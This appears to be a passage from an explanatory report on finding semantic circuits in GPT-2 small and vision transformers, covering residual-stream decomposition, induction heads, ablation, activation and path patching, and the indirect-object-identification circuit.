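# Finding Simple Semantic Circuits in GPT-2 and Vision Transformers: Methods and Known Results

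## What a circuit is, in GPT-2 and in a vision transformer

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that accounts for one of its behaviours, such as a language model completing a sentence with the right person's name or an image model labelling a photograph "corgi". It consists of the internal components that produce the behaviour and the connections between them. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to recover the procedure a network carries out from its learned numbers. There is no description of this procedure to consult, because no programmer wrote it and training only adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs are right.

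Much of this research uses GPT-2, a text model built by OpenAI, and the vision transformer, which classifies images. Both are transformers, and their shared design makes it possible to define a circuit precisely.

### The two models

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) introduced GPT-2 in four sizes, all trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters (learned numbers). According to its Hugging Face model card, it was trained to predict the next word.

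The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Twelve layers then process these vectors in turn. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by one MLP, a feed-forward block that processes each position separately. The model therefore has 144 heads in total. Researchers number both layers and heads from zero, so "head 9.6" is head 6 of layer 9. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each possible next token. A mask prevents each position from using information from later ones. The logits at the last position predict the token that follows the text, so any information used in that prediction must reach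 the last position by the end of the final layer.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied an almost unchanged transformer to images. They cut each image into equal squares, flattened each square's pixel values into a list, and multiplied the list by a learned matrix to get one vector per square, called an image token. An image of $H \times W$ pixels cut into squares of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ image tokens, so a picture 224 pixels on a side gives 196 tokens with 16-pixel squares. Their ViT-Base model has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, the same as GPT-2 small.

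A vision transformer classifies an image instead of predicting the next word, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues put one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It starts out the same for every image, and the attention heads add information to it from the image tokens. Its final state goes into a classification head, which returns one logit per category, or 1,000 for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Unlike GPT-2, a vision transformer has no mask, so every position can draw on every other.

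CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, has no fixed set of categories. It has one encoder for images, which in many versions is a vision transformer, and one for text. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how to classify a picture with CLIP: turn each class name into text, encode it, and pick the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. These similarities can be used in place of logits, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses image-text dot products this way to look for circuits in an open version of CLIP.

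### A running sum, and the graph it implies

No layer in these models overwrites the vectors it receives. Each component computes something and adds the result to what was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream, and most later work on circuits builds on their description. For GPT-2 small, the vector at any position after the last layer is

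$$r_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\sum_{h=0}^{11} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l=0}^{11} m_l ,$$

where $e$ is the embedding (the token's vector plus its position vector), $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. There are 157 terms. Textbooks usually present the heads of a layer as one block, with their outputs stacked and multiplied by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is algebraically the same as letting each head run alone and adding up the results, which is why a head can count as a component in its own right.

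The same holds for the class token of a vision transformer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, go one step further and split each head's term by the position it drew on:

$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{l} m_l + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} c_{l,h,t} ,$$

with $c_{l,h,t}$ for what head $h$ of layer $l$ brought to the class token from token $t$. Summing over $t$ gives a head's whole contribution, and summing over $l$ and $h$ gives a map of which parts of the image mattered. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) adds a restriction: the formula does not carry over directly to architectures in which attention works only inside windows or grids of the image.

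The sum also applies in the middle of the network, so the model can be drawn as a graph. For example, the input to head 9.6 is the embedding plus the outputs of the 108 heads and 9 MLPs in layers 0 to 8, for a total of 118 terms. Each component is a node, and each term is an edge from the component that produced it to the component that receives it. An edge can run directly from layer 0 to layer 11 because a component's output stays in the sum unless a later component writes its negative. With the embedding and the logits as two more nodes, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges.

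The graph describes exactly what a component receives, but what the component does with that input is harder to describe. MLPs and attention patterns are non-linear, and a normalisation step rescales the whole sum before each block, so the effect of removing two edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. A researcher can still change one term, leave the others alone, and watch the output. This operation, called patching, is the basis of nearly every method for finding circuits.

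### Where a head looks and what it copies

Researchers speak of heads that "read", "look" and "write". The verbs are shorthand for matrix multiplication. At every position a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream, using three learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the value vectors with those weights and passes the result through an output matrix $W_O$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor,

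$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The four matrices act only in two pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, called the query-key or QK circuit, determines where the head looks. The product $W_O W_V$, called the output-value or OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and in what form. "Circuit" here means a path through the weights of one head, a narrower sense than elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show that the two jobs are separable. If we run a model without MLPs, record all its attention weights, and then run it again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

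An earlier head can influence a later one through any of its three inputs. Changing the query or key affects which positions the later head attends to, and changing the value affects what information it moves. Some researchers therefore draw three edges into a head for each one in the plain graph, which raises the count for GPT-2 small from 11,611 to 32,491. For vision transformers, Żukowska and colleagues instead give all the heads in a layer one shared input node, which leaves about 2,000 edges in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The number of edges in a whole model thus depends on how researchers draw the graph, and so does the percentage of them that a circuit uses.

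### Definition of a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the definition that most work on GPT-2 follows. They treat the model M as a computational graph and define a circuit as "a subgraph of M responsible for some behavior". Żukowska and colleagues define a circuit as any subset $E_C$ of the model's edges $E$. Faithfulness is a separate, more demanding condition, which requires that performance on the task stay within a small margin of the full model's when only the edges in $E_C$ carry their normal signal. Separating the two is useful because showing that a subgraph is responsible for a behavior is much harder than picking one out.

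*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the word "circuit" earlier, for parts of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. The nodes in these circuits were features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations, often single neurons, that respond to one recognisable thing. The edges were the learned weights between features. The paper describes neurons that detect curves at particular angles, built from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before, and a dog-head detector built from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Wang and colleagues say that their own definition is coarser. Features have to be found before they can be used as nodes, unlike attention heads, which are already separate parts of the model.

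Circuits made of whole components tend to be easier to test than to interpret, because one component can do several unrelated jobs. Olah and colleagues had already found a version of this problem in individual neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. An attention head can move information in 64 dimensions, so it has even more room to do several jobs at once.

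In this report, a circuit is "semantic" when a person can describe what each of its parts does. For instance, the heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers copy a person's name to the end of the sentence. In one CLIP model, Gandelsman and colleagues found a head whose output best matched the phrases "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and they labelled it a shape head. Other heads track colours, locations or the number of objects. A circuit must also specify which heads feed into which, so a list of labelled heads is not enough. A search program can also return a circuit that isn't semantic, with hundreds of edges that reproduce a behaviour faithfully but whose roles nobody can explain.

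### A worked example: the induction pair

The smallest well-understood semantic circuit consists of two heads. Its task is to continue the pattern A B … A with B. For example, given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model should raise the score of "sat" because "sat" followed "cat" earlier.

The first head sits in an early layer and attends from every token to the one before it. At "sat", it attends to "cat" and adds information about "cat" to the residual stream. The vector at "sat" now encodes both its own identity and, in effect, the fact that "cat" came before it. The second head, in a later layer, acts at the second "cat". Its query matches positions that had "cat" just before them. The key at "sat" matches because of the information the first head added, so the second head attends to "sat", and its output-value circuit copies that token's identity forward and raises its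 logit. Elhage and colleagues named the second head an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the first a previous-token head.

The important edge runs from the first head to the *key* input of the second. A one-layer model has no such edge, so it cannot use this method. The induction head's attention pattern alone shows that the head attends to "sat", but not why.

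Elhage and colleagues worked out how the pair of heads functions in a two-layer model with no MLPs, and they tested the heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help on such input, but the heads still attended to the right places. The weights were consistent with this behavior. By a measure based on eigenvalues, which the researchers call imperfect, the induction heads' QK circuits match identical tokens and their OV circuits copy them.

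That is strong evidence about a toy model. In larger models the weights are much harder to read, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. They also argued that these heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, which is its growing accuracy as a text goes on. They had causal evidence for this in small models without MLPs, but acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* examines why models tend to form several induction heads where one might seem enough. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found induction heads in the name-completion circuit, where their output helps mark a name as repeated and is not used to predict the next token directly, so the role a head plays on one task may be only part of what it does.

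### Why GPT-2 small

Researchers study GPT-2 small largely for practical reasons. Its weights are free to download, its 124 million parameters fit on modest hardware, and its 144 heads are few enough to test one at a time. It is also good enough at English to have behaviours worth explaining, while two-layer toy models mostly are not. Earlier work had explained simple behaviours in small models, or complicated behaviours in large models only in broad strokes, and Wang and colleagues placed their study between the two. They picked their task because it is linguistically meaningful and a person can write down an algorithm that solves it.

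Researchers then kept using GPT-2 small because earlier work had used it. In their course notes *Circuit Discovery*, Yao and Prakash (2024) write that the field shifted in 2022 from studying single features or neurons to tracing whole circuits, and they send students to a ready-made notebook on the GPT-2 small circuit. Researchers testing a new search method need a known circuit to compare its results with, and GPT-2 small had one. GPT-2 small is a very weak language model by 2026 standards, so a circuit found in it is evidence about how a transformer can solve a task, but doesn't establish whether a current model solves it the same way.

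### What changes with images

ViT-Base has the same basic architecture as GPT-2 small, but circuit research on vision transformers started later and has produced less. One obstacle is the number of tokens. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so a GPT-2 head has 105 attention weights on it under the causal mask. A vision transformer head has 38,809 for an image with 196 image tokens and a class token. Another obstacle is that image positions lack stable meanings. In sentences built from this template, the tenth token is always the repeated name, whereas a dog's ear can fall on a different patch in each photograph.

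It is hard to say what even a single image patch represents. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph gives the example of a yellow square on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". Image patches have no fixed vocabulary like GPT-2's 50,257 tokens that would determine which label is right. Joseph also lists whether vision transformers have induction heads as an open problem. Every token in these models can attend to every other, so "the token that came next" no longer has an obvious meaning.

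The other obstacle is that images are harder than text to alter for experiments. To test a text circuit, a researcher compares two nearly identical inputs. These are easy to make, because replacing one name with another leaves the sentence grammatical, the same length, and different in exactly one token. In an image, the evidence for "corgi" is spread over dozens of squares, so there is no single token to swap. Blanking out those squares produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, and a change in the output may reflect the strangeness of the picture rather than the missing dog. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on models that combine images and text, Rudman attributes the scarcity of causal work on such models to the lack of good ways to corrupt images. Żukowska and colleagues cut out the whole object and have a second model paint in a plausible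 background. The two pictures then differ in many tokens at once, and the quality of the comparison depends on how well the second model fills in the background.

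## How components are observed and tested

Researchers can record every vector that GPT-2's components produce as the model runs. Some of these vectors are easy to read because the residual stream is a sum, and most circuit studies begin by reading them. But a component can look important even if the model's answer doesn't depend on it, so researchers also test components by changing their outputs.

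### Reading a model without changing it

An attention pattern shows how much weight a head gives to each position, but not what information the head moves from there. If a head at the end of "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" puts most of its weight on "Mary", a natural guess is that it copies the name, but the pattern alone doesn't confirm this. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that records and edits activations, warns against relying too heavily on attention patterns because, by the later layers, the vector at a position may hold information from elsewhere in the text. For example, a head that attends to a full stop may be moving a summary of the sentence.

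Direct logit attribution measures what a component adds to the score of the answer. The final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, is called the unembedding matrix and holds one vector $u$ for each token. A component that writes $c$ at the last position therefore adds

$$\frac{c}{s}\cdot\left(u_{\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{John}}\right)$$

to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", where $s$ is the scale factor of the last normalisation step, taken from the actual run and held fixed. TransformerLens applies this to eight sentences on which GPT-2 small favours the right name by 3.55 logits on average, or about 35 times the probability. Only a few heads contribute much. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 push strongly towards the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 push towards the wrong one.

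The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers were removed. On the same eight sentences, the correct name has no lead until layer 7, gains almost all of its lead in the attention block of layer 9, and then loses some of it.

Researchers also apply the logit lens to the output of a single component. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 raised the scores of the later years. The output of MLP 8 weakly reflected the start year but showed no sign of a comparison.

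Projecting a component's output through the unembedding matrix measures only its direct contribution to the logits. A head in layer 3 can score near zero and still be essential because a head in layer 8 uses its output. MLP 8 likewise turned out to matter despite its low score. A high score doesn't prove that the model needs the component either, since other components may be able to make the same contribution.

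### Removing a component

Ablation replaces a component's output and lets the rest of the model run as usual. What the model loses depends on the replacement.

| Replacement | Information it removes | Information it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including the component's usual average | None |
| Mean over a set of reference inputs | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever the whole set shares |
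| Value on another input (resampling) | Whatever differs between the two inputs | Whatever the two inputs share |

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for a component's output. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every input, later components may rely on that vector as a constant, and zero ablation removes it. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, so they replaced outputs with their means instead.

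The results of mean ablation depend heavily on which inputs are averaged. Every sentence in the name-completion task repeats one name, so an average over these sentences would still contain the information that some name appears twice, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but not the repetition. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

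Resampling is the most selective of the three. Suppose the prompt is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the replacement activations come from "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap disturbs components that depend on which leader is named. It doesn't disturb components that only register that the answer should be a country, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

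An experiment on GPT-2 small shows how much the choice of replacement can change the result. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. When they replaced the output of head 5.6 with its output on a prompt whose number they had blurred with random noise, the rate fell to 82.5%. When the replacement came from a prompt with a different number, the rate was 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved the same way. They suspect that the two heads help the model recognise that a number precedes the hyphen, which is still true after the number is changed but not after it is blurred. Whether these heads belong to the circuit depends on whether the behaviour under study is "continue with a number" or "continue with a suitable number".

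### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching uses the same swap to find where a model carries a particular piece of information. Some papers call it causal tracing or interchange intervention. In its most common form it works like this:

1. Choose a clean and a corrupted prompt of the same length that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John".
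2. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache (store) its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its clean value. Every later component recomputes its output from the altered input.
5. Measure the logit difference again, then repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next activation.

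Researchers usually report the result as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} .$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 1. The effect is $(1-(-2))/(4-(-2)) = 0.5$, so patching the head closes half the gap. A value of 0 means no change, 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the patch made the answer worse.

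TransformerLens patches the residual stream of GPT-2 small in this way, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the giver's name in the second clause matters. During layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the last position, and it stays there. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, points out how little this settles about the computation. The last position might receive the message "John is a repeated name", or it might receive just the name "John", with a later component working out that John is the one to avoid. Either would produce the same picture. (A sweep like this needs one run per activation, and Nanda's post is mainly about a faster estimate from gradients.)

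The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. Both prompts above are in English, mention two people, and need a name as the next word, so the components that handle these facts behave alike in both runs, and patching them has no effect. Both prompts also list the names in the same order in the first clause. If the corrupted prompt reversed that order and kept the same giver, patching would trace the position of the names instead.

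### Restoring a corrupted run or damaging a clean one

The procedure above, called denoising, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run and see whether the answer breaks, which tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. This is called noising, and it is the same operation as resampling ablation.

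Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two can give completely different results. In their example, component C takes input from A and B and feeds the output. The table lists the components that have an effect when patched one at a time.

| Arrangement | Restoring finds | Damaging finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| OR: C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

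Restoring A alone has no effect in the AND arrangement because B is still corrupted, and damaging A alone has no effect in the OR arrangement because B still works. A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss two of the three components.

Restoring a late component can also recover the answer without revealing the earlier components it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoration therefore reveals a cross-section of the circuit, while damage also reveals the head and both words.

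Real models contain something close to the OR arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that such backups usually compensate only in part. They cite a study in which the backup recovered about 70% of the loss, leaving a drop that is much easier to notice than one of 5%.

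### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, every component after it can respond, so the result is a total effect. It doesn't reveal whether the head acts on the logits itself or through others. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. They choose a sender, which is one head, and a receiver, such as the query input of a later head. They also need an original sentence and a new one, in their case the same sentence with three random names. The method takes four runs:

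1. Run the model on the new sentence and store its activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence and store those too.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender **swapped** to its value from the new sentence. Keep all other heads **frozen** at their original values, and let the MLPs and normalisation steps **recompute**. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence once more and overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Everything after the receiver **recomputes**. Measure the logit difference.

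Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every path from the sender to the receiver that passes through one of them. In run 4 the sender has its original value again, so its altered output can affect the answer only through the receiver. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, researchers use the end of the residual stream as the receiver.

The meaning of "direct effect" depends on how a study treats MLPs. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so a head's direct effect includes whatever passes through them. Hanna and colleagues treat each MLP as a separate node, which allowed them to explain the puzzling logit lens results for MLP 8. Patching MLP 8's direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, the drops were 56% for the direct path and 16% for the indirect paths.

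*The Same But Different* (2024) describes path patching as the most standard technique in the field, but adds that, on its own, it only identifies important heads. Path patching finds the edges of a circuit. To determine what information an edge carries, researchers examine attention patterns and weights, or patch from prompts that differ in just one property.

### From single paths to a whole hypothesis

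Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from one route at a time to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. The input reaches the output along four paths, and they give each path its own copy of the input:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. To test it, they feed the original input to the paths on the list and a different input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change. They score it as

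$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unlisted paths get the other input}}{\text{average change when all paths do}} .$$

They tried this on the induction pair described in the previous section, in a two-layer model without MLPs and on ordinary web text. In the simple account, the previous-token head supplies the induction head's key, and the query and value come directly from the tokens. This account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. Adding routes by which other first-layer heads pass on the same tokens raised the score to 48.6%. Letting the heads match the last three tokens instead of one gave 55.2%.

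Many of the words the hypothesis still got wrong had already appeared in the text. One of the two induction heads also seemed to make earlier words that tend to recur more likely to be predicted, whatever came before them. Adding this behavior to the hypothesis raised the figure to 73.5%. So the account that works on repeated random tokens leaves out much of what these heads do on normal text.

A circuit can score 100% without including every component the model uses. For example, if a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any set that contains a majority will get a full score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that their score measures sufficiency, not completeness. They also warn against averaging performance across sentences before comparing the circuit with the model, as Wang and colleagues did when they measured faithfulness. A circuit that scores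 too high on some sentences and too low on others can then look perfect.

### How the choice of corruption and metric changes the answer

Early studies used different methods to corrupt prompts and different measures of the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) made the first systematic comparison of these choices. It compared Gaussian noise, which is added to the vectors of the key words, with token replacement, which swaps those words for similar ones.

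On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", earlier work using noise found a clear peak in the early-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Zhang and Nanda saw this peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it was two to five times lower and hardly stood out when they used token replacement. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

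Zhang and Nanda examined the name movers in GPT-2 small to find out why token replacement and noise give different results. On clean sentences, these heads give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Token replacement exchanges the roles of the two names and leaves this pattern intact. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brought back the full logit difference after token replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Noise seems to damage the mechanism as well as remove the information, though Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable pair of inputs exists. For images, the inpainted backgrounds of Żukowska and colleagues serve the same purpose.

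The results also depended on which words Zhang and Nanda corrupted. Patching missed most of the name movers when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but nearly every variant found all three when they changed the two names in the first clause.

The main finding about metrics is that probability can hide components that work against the right answer. After token replacement, GPT-2 small gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03. Since probability can't fall below zero, a harmful head can lower this by 0.03 at most. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and it did detect the head.

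Heimersheim and Nanda stated the same preference the following year and gave further reasons. Components add to logits, so a head that contributes +2 does so regardless of what the other components contribute. The same +2 might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even worse for exploration, because it registers only the component whose contribution happens to make the answer correct.

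The logit difference can also mislead. In the eight sentences above, it is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. A patch that breaks the model and leaves both names with equal logits brings the difference to 0, which counts as an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and comparing several metrics.

Newer work still uses the basic procedure. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes the same three runs on a pair of minimally different prompts. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score answers, takes its pairs from preferred and rejected completions. It repeats the warning that patching, especially zero ablation, can put a model into states it never normally reaches. *Weight Patching* (2026) revises the approach more, treating activation patching as evidence of where information takes effect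 during a run. That location may be only a point where several signals meet, so *Weight Patching* looks for evidence of the source in the model's parameters.

### Patching part of an activation

A head or MLP can do several jobs at once, so researchers would often like to patch a single direction inside its activation. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are a component's activations on two inputs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B along $v$ gives

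$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + \left(v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B\right)v .$$

Researchers often choose $v$ by using an optimiser to find the direction whose patch best changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can go wrong by combining two unrelated directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The disconnected direction differs between the inputs, but no later component uses it. The dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both inputs.

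A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (disconnected, dormant), and input A gives $(1, 0)$ while input B gives $(-1, 0)$. Only the second coordinate can affect the output, and it is 0 for both inputs, so this component plays no part in distinguishing A from B. Patching from A into B along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes B's activation to $(0, 1)$. The dormant coordinate is now 1, a value that neither input produces, and the output changes as if the patched direction held the information that distinguishes A from B.

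Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the name-completion task. It seemed to encode the position of the names, but it was in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They expect similar directions in any MLP between two components that pass information to each other.

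Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to the word "illusion". In their view, the algebra reflects how networks spread information over many neurons, and it is normal for a direction to have an unused component. They also argue that the test for an illusion would lead us to reject good explanations. The test removes the disconnected part of $v$ and checks whether patching the remaining direction still works. They apply it to a toy network from the original paper that copies its input, and to the one neuron that everyone agrees does the copying. Patching that neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, but patching the stripped direction changes it only to 1.8.

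That result depends on leaving the stripped direction shorter than length 1. If the direction is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the result is 5. Because the toy network has only one output, any direction that affects that output would pass the test after rescaling, whether or not the direction is genuine, so the example can't resolve the disagreement.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the suspect MLP directions flipped the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, while the rate in their own studies of other models often reaches about 85%. They interpret the low rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, the fall in the logit difference, which can be large even when the answer doesn't change.

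Neither side thinks researchers should stop patching directions. Makelov and colleagues found one they trust for the same position information in the same task. Earlier manual work had shown where in the network to look, and they checked the direction's role with further experiments on the mechanism instead of relying only on the change in output.

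## The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The earlier name-completion examples come from a circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small. They tried to explain one of the model's behaviours from the input tokens to the logits. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and their circuit fails the hardest test of one of them.

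### The task

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and John is the subject. One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument. Afterwards [B] said to". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words, all one token long. Each template has two versions, one with the repeated name first in the opening clause and one with it second.

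Across 100,000 of these sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the subject's by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of cases. The correct name had a mean probability of 49%. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

Wang and colleagues used the three-name sentences described earlier for path patching and ablation. These sentences, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", have no single right answer.

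### Heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. At each stage, they ran path patching from every head to the components they had already found, kept the heads with large effects, and then ran other experiments to find out what those heads do.

Wang et al. first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the last token, "to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Most other heads had little direct effect.

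On average, the three helpful heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more attention they gave to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's output-value circuit and the unembedding matrix. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

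Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' output-value circuits, the heads scored 98% on the same copying test, compared with 12% for an average head. They called these heads negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later found that head 10.7 behaves similarly on ordinary text.

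### Heads that steer the name movers

The next problem was why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of the first "John". Their value inputs only determine what they copy. Their keys can't explain the preference either, because the causal mask keeps information from later in the sentence, including which name is repeated, out of the vectors at "Mary" and the first "John". That leaves the query at "to", which can use information from the whole sentence.

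Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. At the token "to", these heads give an average of 51% of their attention to the second "John".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on two kinds of information. A token signal would contain the name "John" and make the name movers avoid that name wherever it occurs. A position signal would contain the location of the first "John" and make them avoid that location whatever name is there. In a normal sentence, both signals have the same effect. Wang and colleagues therefore built sentences in which the signals conflict, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these sentences into the original runs.

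Suppose the original is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Swapping the names in the first clause keeps John as the subject but moves his first mention, so only the position signal is inverted. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Making Mary the giver inverts both signals. Combining these changes gives six cases, with the following logit differences:

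| Name in the token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's, as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The indirect object's | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}} .$$

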